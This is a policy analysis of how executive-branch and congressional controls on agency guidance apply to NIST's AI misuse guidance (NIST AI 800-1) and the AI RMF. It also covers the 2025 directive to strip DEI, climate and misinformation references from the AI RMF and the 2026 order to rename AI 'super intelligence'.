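OMB's *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007) responded to complaints that agencies were using guidance to make what were in effect new rules without going through the rulemaking process. A regulator usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. It can issue a memorandum without those steps, and companies that need its approval may feel they have to obey.

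OMB defines a guidance document as a statement of general applicability and future effect that sets out a policy on a statutory, regulatory or "technical" issue. The word "technical" extends the definition to NIST, which has no AI regulations to interpret. OMB also counts the effects of voluntary compliance, so NIST AI 800-1 can qualify even though no developer has to follow it.

The definition of guidance excludes "solely scientific research". In OMB's example, a summary of one clinical trial isn't guidance, but the Dietary Guidelines for Americans are, because they use such research to recommend what people should eat. NIST AI 800-1 is like the dietary guidelines because it also makes recommendations, while a report on a single uplift study would be like the trial summary.

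Most of the bulletin applies only to "significant" guidance, meaning guidance that the agency can reasonably expect to have at least one of four effects.

| Effect | Would NIST AI 800-1 have it? |
|---|---|
| An annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or material harm to the economy, jobs, public safety or state governments, among other things | Possibly. Ten developers that each spent an extra $10 million a year on testing and security would reach the figure. But the guidance would have to cause that spending, and large developers already do some of this work. |
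| Serious inconsistency or interference with another agency's actions | Possibly since 2026, when the NSA gained a role in setting thresholds. |
| A material change to benefits, grants, user fees or loan programs | No. |
| Novel legal or policy issues arising from legal mandates, the president's priorities or the principles of Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order on OIRA's reviews | Probably. When to withhold a dangerous model is a new policy question, and both Biden and Trump made AI a priority. |

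In an example close to NIST's case, OMB reasoned that if an agency announced the conditions under which it considered a product unsafe, companies might change their behavior enough to affect the economy, even though the announcement was not binding. OMB's 2005 proposal went further and classed guidance on "novel or complex scientific or technical issues" as significant. That category would have covered NIST AI 800-1 and much else that NIST publishes, but OMB left it out of the final test.

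The bulletin would barely change the text of NIST AI 800-1. Significant guidance has to identify its issuer, date, audience and legal basis, and avoid words such as "must" except when describing a legal requirement. NIST already calls the January draft "voluntary guidelines" and provides most of these details, though it would need to correct its citation of the U.S. Code. A senior official would have to approve the final version, and NIST would have to accept requests to change or withdraw it.

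If the guidance met the economic part of the test, NIST would also have to publish a response to comments. That response could have been valuable, because NIST has never explained why it stopped telling developers to set their own risk thresholds. But the bulletin creates no rights enforceable in court, so if NIST ignored it, only executive branch officials could make NIST comply.

In January 2007, President George W. Bush issued an executive order requiring agencies to send significant guidance documents to OIRA, as the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the OMB Regulatory Review Process by Executive Order 13422* describes. President Obama revoked the order two years later, but Orszag (2009), in *Guidance for Regulatory Review*, told agencies that OIRA had reviewed such documents before 2007 and would continue to do so.

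### Executive Order 13891 and the Commerce Department's rule

In October 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13891, which set stricter procedures for guidance. OMB (2019) told agencies that the order overrode the 2007 bulletin wherever both applied. The order defined guidance more narrowly than the bulletin, covering only statements "intended to have future effect on the behavior of regulated parties". NIST regulates nobody, so the natural reading excludes NIST AI 800-1. An administration that wanted to include it could argue that other agencies regulate AI developers, and that the definition doesn't specify which agency must regulate them.

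The Department of Commerce's *Promoting the Rule of Law Through Improved Agency Guidance Documents* (2020) implemented the order for all the department's bureaus. The department gave NIST its own web page for petitions, so it evidently thought NIST might issue guidance documents. The department's three examples of guidance, however, came from bureaus with legal rules or proceedings to explain: a guide to fishing quotas, a manual for patent trials and instructions for filing documents in trade cases.

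For significant guidance, the rule required OIRA review, at least 30 days of public comment and a public response to major concerns. The Secretary or a bureau head appointed by the president had to approve the document personally, which at NIST would have meant the director. Anyone could petition to change or withdraw any guidance document, significant or not, and the department had to answer within 90 days. The department also said it would not keep a guidance document in effect unless it was available through a central website, so officials could have retired a document by leaving it off the site.

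The rule took effect on October 28, 2020. Eighty-four days later, on his first day in office, President Biden revoked the order behind it with Executive Order 13992 and told agencies to rescind any rules that implemented the revoked order. Commerce took almost four years to do so. In its repeal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on December 18, the department said the rule had deprived it of necessary flexibility. Commerce treated both the rule and its repeal as matters of internal procedure, so it adopted each without first inviting comments.

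NIST released its July 2024 draft before the rule was repealed and its January 2025 draft four weeks after. The repeal made no obvious difference. NIST allowed 45 days for comments on the first draft and 59 on the second, both well over the 30 days the rule had required.

Supporters of the 2019 order think revoking it encouraged agencies to regulate through guidance. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the number of federal guidance documents grew by 46 percent between fall 2020 and summer 2022, to almost 110,000. That figure alone doesn't show that the revocation caused the growth, or how many of the documents pressured anyone.

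### Trump's orders of 2025

Trump froze new rules on January 20, 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1. The freeze covered guidance documents, according to a PolicyRisk summary. Trump also asked agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect, but this had little relevance to a draft, which has no effective date. A final version, however, would have needed approval from a department head whom Trump had chosen.

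Eleven days later Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it issues a new one. The order (Federal Register, 2025) defines "regulation" to include guidance documents and policy statements "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy", and doesn't limit them to statements aimed at regulated parties. NIST AI 800-1 could therefore count as a "regulation" under the order even though it doesn't regulate anyone.

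OMB's instructions are narrower. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) applies the ten-for-one requirement only to guidance that is final and significant, has gone through OIRA review and imposes costs. Clark, then OIRA's acting head, took the test for significance from Executive Order 13891, which Biden had revoked four years earlier. But he did not repeat that order's definition of a guidance document, so it isn't clear whether the requirement is still limited to guidance for regulated parties.

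Suppose NIST had finished NIST AI 800-1 in late 2025. It would have faced the following steps:

1. NIST asks OIRA whether the document is significant. If OIRA decides that it isn't, the ten-for-one requirement doesn't apply.
2. If OIRA decides that it is, OIRA reviews the text and can ask for changes. NIST also has to estimate what the guidance would cost developers.
3. The Commerce Department finds ten cost-cutting actions to offset it. NIST has few regulations to repeal, but Clark treats a cabinet department as one agency, so the Secretary could use savings from, say, fisheries or export rules.
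4. If the department doesn't want to do this, it can ask for an exemption.

OIRA may exempt guidance with trivial costs, and Clark's example is a rule that costs $50,000 in total. NIST could also argue that guidance on weapons and cyberattacks serves national security. It would need an analysis showing that security was the main direct benefit, and OIRA would have to agree that applying the order would be impracticable or against the public interest. The order also tells OMB's director to exempt anything at the request of the president's chief of staff or deputy chief of staff for policy. The White House could use this to let through a version it liked while holding back one it disliked.

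The cost of voluntary guidance is hard to estimate. *New OIRA Guidance on Guidance*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls it "tricky" to assess the effects of documents that are nonbinding by definition. A developer might delay a release because of NIST's advice, alarming results from its own tests or nervous customers. OIRA could plausibly accept a cost estimate close to zero or one in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

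The system also gives NIST a reason to write weaker guidance. A recommendation to delay any model that exceeds a stated threshold would probably cost developers more than a recommendation to "consider" a delay, so OIRA would be more likely to find it significant and require offsets. OIRA weighs benefits when it reviews a document, but benefits such as preventing an attack would not reduce the costs that the department has to offset.

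Loosening guidance is easier. Clark allows a final guidance document that lowers costs to count as one of the ten offsetting actions. Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation* reports that OIRA also shortened its reviews of deregulatory actions in October 2025, and it includes guidance among the actions OIRA reviews. If NIST AI 800-1 were final, the department could earn a credit by weakening it. Withdrawing the draft would probably earn nothing, because Clark's credit for abandoned proposals covers significant proposed rules that an agency formally withdraws. The department therefore gains little from withdrawing the draft over leaving it unfinished.

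Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025) extended OIRA review to independent agencies and declared a policy of presidential "supervision and control of the entire executive branch". NIST was already under that control as part of the Commerce Department. Because of the order, however, Congress could no longer exempt the guidance from OIRA review simply by assigning it to an independent commission. No OMB memorandum that the White House listed through June 2026 has a title suggesting that it restores Executive Order 13891.

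### Controls set by Congress

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and invite comments, but exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy. NIST AI 800-1 either falls within that exemption or isn't a rule at all, so the Act does not require NIST to invite comments on it. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency that may issue an interpretive rule without inviting comments may also change it without doing so. NIST could probably publish, rewrite or withdraw its guidance without inviting comments too.

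The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quick way to cancel a rule. An agency must send each new rule to Congress and GAO before it takes effect. Congress can then pass a resolution of disapproval, which opponents cannot filibuster in the Senate, and the president can sign or veto it. The act borrows the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition of "rule". The Department of Transportation's *Background on Guidance* explains that this definition includes guidance, even though guidance doesn't bind the public. In 2018 Congress used the act to cancel a five-year-old Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans, after GAO concluded that it was a rule.

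Congress could not use the act against a draft. If NIST issued a final version, a member of Congress could ask GAO whether it was a rule. NIST could reasonably argue that it wasn't, because the guidance neither interprets a law nor announces how NIST will use any power over developers. If GAO decided it was a rule, Congress could cancel the guidance by resolution, and NIST could not reissue it in "substantially the same" form without a new law. A president could withdraw the guidance without Congress, but unlike a resolution, that would not stop a later president from bringing it back.

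The Information Quality Act, passed in 2000, lets affected people ask an agency to correct information it has published. A developer might use the act to dispute NIST's statement that leading models often match human experts on the easier biology tests. It could not use the act to challenge NIST's advice to err on the side of caution, because that is a recommendation and not a factual claim.

In 2019 OMB tightened its instructions under the act. Agencies now have to describe the data and methods behind influential analysis well enough for "qualified third parties" to reproduce it, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *New Guidelines on the Use of Scientific Information Issued by OMB*. Outsiders need that information to check NIST's findings. But Government Executive's *White House's Push for More Oversight of Agency Data* (2019) reported concern that the administration would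 use the policy to sideline scientific research. That risk would be acute for research on misuse, because publishing every detail of a study on making viruses could help an attacker. Under a strict reading of the policy, NIST might be unable to rely on its best evidence.

NIST itself decides requests for correction under the Information Quality Act, and people whose requests it denies have little recourse. In 2020 a group that believes explosives brought down World Trade Center Building 7 asked NIST to correct its report on the collapse. NIST refused, and a federal judge dismissed the group's lawsuit for lack of standing. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the act gives the public no legal right to accurate information.

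### Why a court would probably refuse to hear a challenge

Someone who sues over an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act usually has to show that it is "final agency action". The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that the decision must complete the agency's decision-making, and must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. In that case, Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a wildlife agency's opinion on how to protect endangered fish. The opinion was advisory in form, but the Court treated it as final because the agency that ran the local dams risked breaking the law by ignoring it.

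As a draft, NIST AI 800-1 fails both parts of the test. A final version would pass the first part but probably fail the second, because a developer that ignored it would break no federal law. A closer precedent is *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (2002), in which the tobacco industry challenged an Environmental Protection Agency report that classified secondhand smoke as a carcinogen. The industry argued that the report was leading others to restrict smoking. The appeals court, which covers NIST's home state of Maryland, held that such reactions did not make the report reviewable. The argument for review would be stronger if a law penalized developers for ignoring NIST's guidance or rewarded them for following it.

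A challenger also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court could remedy. A developer that spent money following NIST's recommendations would have done so voluntarily. A person who feared a pandemic would have to argue that weak guidance would lead a developer to release a dangerous model, that somebody would use it to make a virus, and that the virus would reach them. Courts are reluctant to base standing on a chain of independent decisions like this. The strongest challenger might be a company that lost a contract because it didn't follow the guidance. Its injury would be concrete, but NIST could answer that the customer had caused it.

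Withdrawing a final version would be just as hard to challenge, because withdrawing voluntary advice normally changes no one's legal duties. In *California Communities Against Toxics v. EPA* (2019), another appeals court refused to review a memorandum in which the EPA reversed an air pollution policy it had followed since 1995, because the memorandum had no direct legal consequences.

Courts can also order an agency to take an action it has unlawfully failed to take, but the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that this applies only to a specific action the law requires. No statute requires NIST to finish NIST AI 800-1, so a court could not order it to. A lawsuit over the AI RMF would have a stronger legal basis, since Congress told NIST to produce and update that framework, but the plaintiff would still need standing.

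NIST has a more formal process for withdrawing the computer security standards that bind federal agencies. In June 2025 it proposed withdrawing one that sets out a method for checking that nobody has altered a message. The notice, listed on Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page, invited public comments before NIST sent the proposal to the Secretary for approval.

### Whether the controls should cover NIST

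NIST has its own checks, which do not depend on OMB's test for significance. Its editorial review boards examine technical publications before release, and another board revisits its older publications on cryptography. NIST also routinely asks for comments on drafts, as it did in 2026 for guides to the security of AI data centers and storage systems. These practices improve the text, but they give outsiders no way to make NIST publish its reasons for a decision or reconsider it.

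The best argument for applying the White House controls is that NIST can influence legislators and companies without regulatory powers, and a duty to answer comments and petitions would make it explain its choices. An elected president's staff also have a fair claim to review advice about acceptable risk.

OIRA's staff are much less qualified to judge whether a biology test is valid. Review could also take months, and in the meantime developers might release new models that the guidance doesn't cover. The controls also address a problem that NIST mostly doesn't have, since it issues no permits that it could deny to developers who ignore its advice.

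The 2007 bulletin's broad definition of guidance almost certainly covers NIST AI 800-1, while the definition in Executive Order 13891 probably did not. Whether Executive Order 14192 covers it depends largely on whether OIRA calls the document significant, and the fourth part of the test for significance is loose enough to let OIRA decide either way. NIST could make a finding of significance less likely by publishing its testing methods separately from its advice on when to release a model. Methods for testing products still count as guidance under the bulletin, but they raise fewer policy questions. NIST's draft on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, is closer to a document limited to testing methods.

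It isn't clear whether OIRA has ever ruled on NIST AI 800-1. Clark instructed agencies to get a ruling before they publish, so NIST would not need one while the guidance remained a dormant draft.

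## The 2025 directive to revise the AI RMF

In an AI action plan published on July 23, 2025, the White House instructed NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". It did not use any of its controls on guidance documents to do this. Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) refers to policies meant to bring underrepresented groups into an organization and treat them fairly. Read literally, the instruction affects two passages in the framework, neither of which deals with misuse or catastrophic risk. NIST appears to have published no draft of the revision by early December 2026.

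### Executive Order 14179 and the stated reasons

President Trump ordered the plan in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which he signed on January 23, three days after revoking Biden's order on AI. He said the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and gave his advisers 180 days to write the plan, which was meant to keep the United States dominant in AI.

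Trump also told the advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. The review covered NIST AI 800-1 and the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST issued in July 2024 as a companion to the AI RMF. It did not cover the AI RMF itself, because NIST had published it nine months before Biden signed his order. Changing the framework therefore required a separate instruction.

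The instruction to revise the AI RMF appears in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". Presidential advisers Michael Kratsios (science), David Sacks (AI) and Marco Rubio (national security) signed the plan's introduction. A recommendation from advisers has no legal force of its own, but the Secretary of Commerce answers to the president, and NIST says the plan "tasked" it with the revision.

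The White House gave no specific reason for editing the AI RMF. It placed the instruction in a section on free speech and American values, where it argued that the AI the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". In the plan's introduction, the advisers promised to reject "radical climate dogma", which they saw as an obstacle to building data centers and power plants. Trump explained his objection to DEI in an executive order on federal AI purchases, signed the day the plan came out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) quotes the order's description of such ideologies as "destructive" and reports its claim that DEI distorts facts about race and sex. The White House did not identify in the plan any false statement in the AI RMF or any AI system that had become less truthful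 because its developer followed the framework.

### The passages affected

The words "misinformation" and "climate" do not appear in AI RMF 1.0. The phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" appears twice. A broader reading of the directive would also cover 12 other passages, nine that recommend diverse teams or varied opinions and three on the environmental impact of computing.

| Passage | Practice that a deletion would remove | Reading |
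|---|---|---|
| Govern 3 | Giving priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk | Literal |
| Appendix A, on design | Counting DEI experts among the people who design a system | Literal |
| Govern 3.1 | Having a diverse team inform decisions about risk | Broad |
| Map 1.2 | Seeking demographic diversity and broad expertise among the people who study a system's context, and recording who took part | Broad |
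| Seven passages in sections 2, 3 and 5 and Appendices A and C | Seeking varied opinions to expose hidden assumptions and new risks | Broad |
| Measure 2.12 | Assessing and documenting the environmental impact of training and managing a model | Broad |
| Section 1.2.4 and Appendix B | Considering the energy use and environmental cost of computing along with other risks | Broad |

If NIST deleted the whole Govern 3 category to get rid of its heading, it would remove more than the White House asked for. The second of the category's two subcategories, Govern 3.2, has nothing to do with diversity. It advises organizations to define who oversees an AI system and what each person's role is.

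Govern 3.1 lists disciplines, experience and expertise as kinds of diversity alongside demographics, so deleting the whole list would also remove the advice to include people with different expertise. A company testing whether its model could help someone grow a dangerous virus needs a virologist on the team, since software engineers might not recognize a useful answer. NIST could keep that advice by deleting only the word "demographics".

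Removing Measure 2.12 would take away a prompt to estimate how much electricity and water a model uses. Large developers would probably still track electricity because they pay for it, but they would have less reason to publish the figures.

NIST could interpret the directive even more broadly and cut the framework's references to the environment. The framework's definition of a safe system, taken from an international standard, covers danger to the environment, and its definition of harm includes harm to the planet. Neither passage is about climate change, so the White House's wording doesn't justify cutting them. NIST might also reword the mention of "equality and equity" in the section on fairness, but Congress requires the framework to define fairness and bias.

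### Misuse and catastrophic risk

Even on the broad reading, the directive does not apply to any passage in AI RMF 1.0 on misuse or catastrophic risk. The three subjects do not appear in the advice to stop development when "catastrophic risks are present" or in the brief mention of abuse and misuse in the section on security. They are also absent from NIST's advice to anticipate unintended uses, test systems regularly for safety and keep a way of deactivating them. A revision based on the broad reading could still weaken work on misuse indirectly, by removing the advice to include people from different disciplines.

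The Generative AI Profile is more exposed. According to AgentCertified, a compliance website, the Profile names 12 categories of risk and suggests more than 200 voluntary actions. Three of the categories overlap with the directive: environmental impacts, harmful bias and homogenization, and information integrity. Information integrity includes the risk that people will use AI for large-scale disinformation campaigns, a form of deliberate misuse. The weapons and information security categories do not overlap with the directive.

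It isn't clear that the directive applies to the Profile. The White House cited only AI RMF 1.0 in a footnote to the instruction, and NIST also refers to version 1.0 when it restates the task. Yet the directive lists misinformation, which the Profile discusses and the framework does not. The advisers may have had the Profile in mind, used the framework's name for everything NIST had published around it, or listed subjects they disliked without checking whether the framework mentioned them.

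### The plan's other instructions to NIST

In the same plan, the White House gave NIST and its testing center more work on dangerous models. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes instructions to:

- evaluate advanced models, in partnership with their developers, for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
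- look for back doors and foreign influence in AI systems made by adversaries;
- test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points;
- publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations;
- help write security standards for data centers that handle military and intelligence work;
- add AI to the standards and practices of teams that respond to cybersecurity incidents;
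- consider turning a NIST program on detecting deepfakes into a formal guideline for forensic evidence.

The White House therefore wanted NIST to study foreign propaganda and fabricated evidence, but also to remove any mention of misinformation from the AI RMF. These positions are compatible if the objection is to officials judging what Americans say to each other, because a court that checks whether a video is genuine isn't policing opinions. But a framework that never mentions false information doesn't prompt the companies following it to consider whether their chatbots could help a foreign government mislead voters.

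America's AI Action Plan warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" and asked NIST and other agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. It did not ask NIST to set a capability threshold or to specify which test results should delay a release. The plan expanded NIST's work on measuring misuse risk but left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, as the AI RMF had.

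### Progress on the revision

By June 2026 NIST had posted a notice that the AI RMF "is being revised". In August it said on its website that a revised version was "in progress" and repeated the White House's instruction. By early December, more than 16 months after the plan came out, NIST seems not to have published a draft, opened a comment period or released a revised version. It wrote the original framework in 18 months and had a complete first draft in less than eight.

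Deleting two phrases would take little time, so NIST is probably either preparing a larger revision or treating this one as a low priority. It has not explained the delay. It had no Senate-confirmed director from January 2025 until May 2026, which may have made it harder to settle a contentious text. Staff may also be reluctant to make the change, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on version 1.0. On April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure. A profile applies the framework's functions to a particular setting, and this one will recommend practices to operators that use AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a guide to the agency's AI work last edited on September 30, 2026, still lists the framework and the concept note. The current AI RMF is still the 2023 text, including Govern 3.

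NIST has made more visible progress on the plan's incident response task. It held a workshop on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It also lists future work, such as updating NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents and helping model developers prepare for them. NIST is also taking comments on its draft about uplift and, until December 18, on a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems. NIST can evidently still run an open process under this administration, but it has not yet started one for the AI RMF.

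### How the procedure compares with 2021–2023

Congress set the subjects of the AI RMF, but NIST decided what to say about them, and it began by asking the public which risks the framework should cover. In 2025 the White House chose the changes and left NIST to make them. NIST's technical staff had not publicly proposed the deletions, and the plan cited no complaints from organizations that use the framework.

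The White House asked the public for suggestions for the plan in February 2025 and received more than 10,000 comments. But the request was about AI policy in general and did not propose any changes to the AI RMF, so people who supported Govern 3 didn't know it was at risk and had no reason to defend it.

If NIST opened a draft revision for comment, commenters could persuade it to keep Govern 3.2, preserve the advice about mixing disciplines or leave the Profile unchanged. They could not easily persuade it to keep the heading of Govern 3, because that would mean disregarding the White House. During the original consultation, NIST could accept or reject a suggestion on its merits, and it did both.

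NIST made commitments in 2023 that ought to govern the revision. In the opening pages of AI RMF 1.0, it promised to number each version, using 1.1 for a minor revision and a new first digit for a major one, and to include a table dating and describing every change. In an appendix, NIST said it aimed to update the framework "through an open, transparent process" to which everyone affected could contribute. If NIST keeps these promises, readers will be able to see exactly what it removed. However, a court would almost certainly not enforce them, and NIST has not promised to publish its reasons.

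### Contracts, names, staff and money

The administration has also influenced NIST's AI work without changing the framework's text. The earliest example was a change to NIST's research agreements with members of a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits, which its AI Safety Institute had set up to help develop testing methods. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a new version. NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and removed a task on tracing the origin of digital content. It had also asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", a goal it linked to human flourishing and economic competitiveness, two of the aims in Executive Order 14179.

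NIST made these changes within about six weeks of the order. Research agreements don't go out for public comment, and outsiders learned of the new wording only because a journalist obtained it. The changes may have had more effect than editing the AI RMF would have, since they showed researchers which problems NIST wanted them to work on.

On June 3, 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had issued only voluntary guidance, so the complaint exaggerated its power. The Commerce Department told the renamed center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

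The center therefore kept its work on the kinds of misuse that NIST AI 800-1 addresses, although its name no longer includes "safety". The word "demonstrable" might narrow that work. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by giving it software to attack, but it is much harder to demonstrate a risk that depends on a future model or an event that has never happened, as many catastrophic risks do.

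The consortium changed more slowly. In the Action Plan, the White House called it the "NIST AI Consortium" and asked it to help identify techniques and metrics "to promote the development of AI", but NIST didn't formally change its name and purpose until May 2026.

Cuts to staff and money are less targeted, because they also affect technical work that nobody objects to. Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, left in February 2025. That month *Axios* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees, although it dismissed far fewer. In May the White House asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million. Congress still funded NIST's AI research for 2026, but it set a maximum and no minimum for spending through the testing center, so the Commerce Department can spend less without defying Congress.

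For catastrophic risk, staffing probably matters more than the deletions in the AI RMF. A center without biologists can't run a good study of whether a model helps novices make a virus, whatever NIST's guidance recommends. The White House recognized this when it called for recruiting researchers, but NIST was losing staff that same year. In 2026 the center lost another head and began reporting to the White House. These changes are unlikely to help it recruit scientists who value independence.

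### The charge of political editing

Critics of the directive worry that the administration's approach could sideline discussion of algorithmic fairness and human rights, according to Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high stakes path to global dominance*. The law firm Arnold & Porter advises in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that companies relying on the AI RMF may have to supplement it if they want to keep managing the risks that NIST removes. A company that operates in several countries might keep using the 2023 text for that reason, and the framework would then no longer provide the common vocabulary that NIST intended.

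The method is also open to objection, because the White House named subjects to remove without arguing that NIST had made mistakes about them. Other scientists could examine Secretary Weeks's 1953 claim that the Bureau's battery tests were not objective enough, but they cannot check a list of unwelcome subjects in the same way.

The administration's defenders can reply that the framework was already political. Congress told NIST to cover fairness and bias, but it did not mention workforce diversity or the environmental cost of computing. NIST added those subjects under President Biden, who had made racial equity a priority for the whole government on his first day in office. In AI RMF 1.0, NIST asserted, without citing evidence, that diverse teams share ideas more openly. It also named sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI. Reasonable people disagree about whether a hospital's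 risk officer should have to consider either subject. A new administration's appointees can revise such choices just as the previous administration's appointees could publish them, and voters had just elected a president who campaigned against DEI.

This defense is convincing for the heading of Govern 3. Whether to give priority to DEI in hiring is a question of values, and NIST has no scientific authority to settle it. There is no sign that Biden's White House dictated the heading, and NIST put its drafts out for comment, but the heading is still a value judgment rather than a measurement.

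The defense is weaker for Measure 2.12. The amount of electricity a model uses is a fact, even if an administration considers it unimportant, and the passage only recommends that organizations assess and record it, not that they reduce it. Removing the passage would leave companies and the public with less information for forming their own opinions about energy and climate.

The defense also does not justify the procedure. An elected government could have asked NIST to publish a draft, explain each deletion and answer objections, and still have got its way on questions of value. NIST may yet do this. If it does not, the directive will have shown that a single line in a White House plan can remove a subject from the AI RMF. A later president could in the same way remove the advice to stop development when catastrophic risks are present, which Congress never required NIST to include.

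## The 2026 order to say "super intelligence", and how fast NIST's texts changed

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed its main AI web page within a day, but it has not yet published a draft of the AI RMF revision that the White House requested in July 2025. The new order affects far more of NIST's writing than that request did, but it doesn't appear to have changed how NIST tests AI systems or what it advises people to do about them.

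### What the order requires

Trump announced the change on September 22 in a speech to the United Nations. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, quotes his complaint that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Trump had polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network. "Superior intelligence" won at least one poll, but "super intelligence" got 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes in another. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the order cites no other consultation. NIST had consulted far more widely on the AI RMF.

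*Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives the order's number as 14434. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other documents that are not statutes. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents.

A president can't amend a statute by order, so the U.S. Code still uses the term "artificial intelligence". The order defines super intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 already counts as AI. That section covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", which includes spam filters as well as the most advanced language models.

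Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. Kratsios also had to consider whether to change the statutes that mention AI. The deadline was November 28. No proposal seems to have become public since, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. On December 6, Giella (2026) still quoted the borrowed definition in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

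A new definition of AI could affect NIST much more than a new name would. According to the notes in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, Congress enacted the definition of AI and NIST's AI mandate in the same act. If Congress only replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in both places, NIST's duties would stay the same. But if it also defined super intelligence as systems that outperform human experts, NIST would no longer have to maintain a risk framework for ordinary hospital software.

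### How quickly NIST complied

The White House posted the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), at 5:17 p.m. Eastern time on September 29. In early August, the menu on NIST's website still listed "Artificial intelligence" as a topic (NIST, 2026). NIST last edited its page on the topic at 3:49 p.m. on September 30, less than 23 hours after the order appeared, and by then the page was titled "Super intelligence". The page also has a new web address, and its description refers to NIST's "super intelligence efforts".

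NIST changed its wording sooner than some of the president's own staff. On October 8 Trump called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY", but the White House was still using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which relied on Axios's reporting. At NASA, senior officials pressed staff to make the changes faster and some employees raised concerns, according to internal documents and meeting recordings described in Dinner's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026). There is no similar evidence from inside NIST, so its speed could reflect pressure, a wish to avoid trouble or an efficient web team.

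NIST's testing center changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI in the same period, and NIST was using the new name by November 24. When the Secretary of Commerce renamed the center in June 2025, he announced the change and gave the center new priorities. The 2026 change seems to have come without a similar announcement. The center's staff were reporting to the White House by November, but that was a separate change, since the order deals with vocabulary, not supervision.

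No statute sets the center's name yet. The House bill to establish the center would put "AI" in its legal name, and the order could not change that. Officials might still call it something else, because Trump has also ordered the Department of Defense to use the name Department of War.

### Changed words and changed methods

A reader can check whether a change affects only the wording or also the method by putting the old term back and seeing whether the document's recommendations change. The table applies this test to NIST's main changes since the order.

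| NIST text or body | Date in 2026 | Change of words | Change of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic page on AI | September 30 | New title, description and address | None |
| Testing center | Autumn | CAISI became CAISSI | None that NIST has linked to the name |
| SP 800-221, draft revision | October 22 | "Super intelligence" in a list of risk areas | Several, none linked to the order |
| Report on a May workshop | November 2 | "SI incidents" | None apparent |
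| SP 2400-801, draft on uplift | November 24 | "SI" in the title | No earlier version to compare |

SP 800-221, the guide to weighing technology risks against an organization's other risks, is the best comparison because NIST published the original in 2023 and has described what is new in the October draft. Changing "super intelligence" back to "artificial intelligence" in NIST's list of risk areas would not affect the guide's advice.

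NIST also lists changes that do affect the advice. The draft updates the material on risk culture (how an organization's people think about risk) and risk capacity (the most risk it could bear). It explains how to use a risk register, a running list of known risks, in workforce decisions. For example, a hospital whose register showed that only one employee could restore its patient records might decide to train a second. NIST also recognizes several ways of quantifying risk, both in a single area and across all areas. Witte explains in the draft's abstract that the guide now aims to help organizations manage risk in line with version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST published after the original guide.

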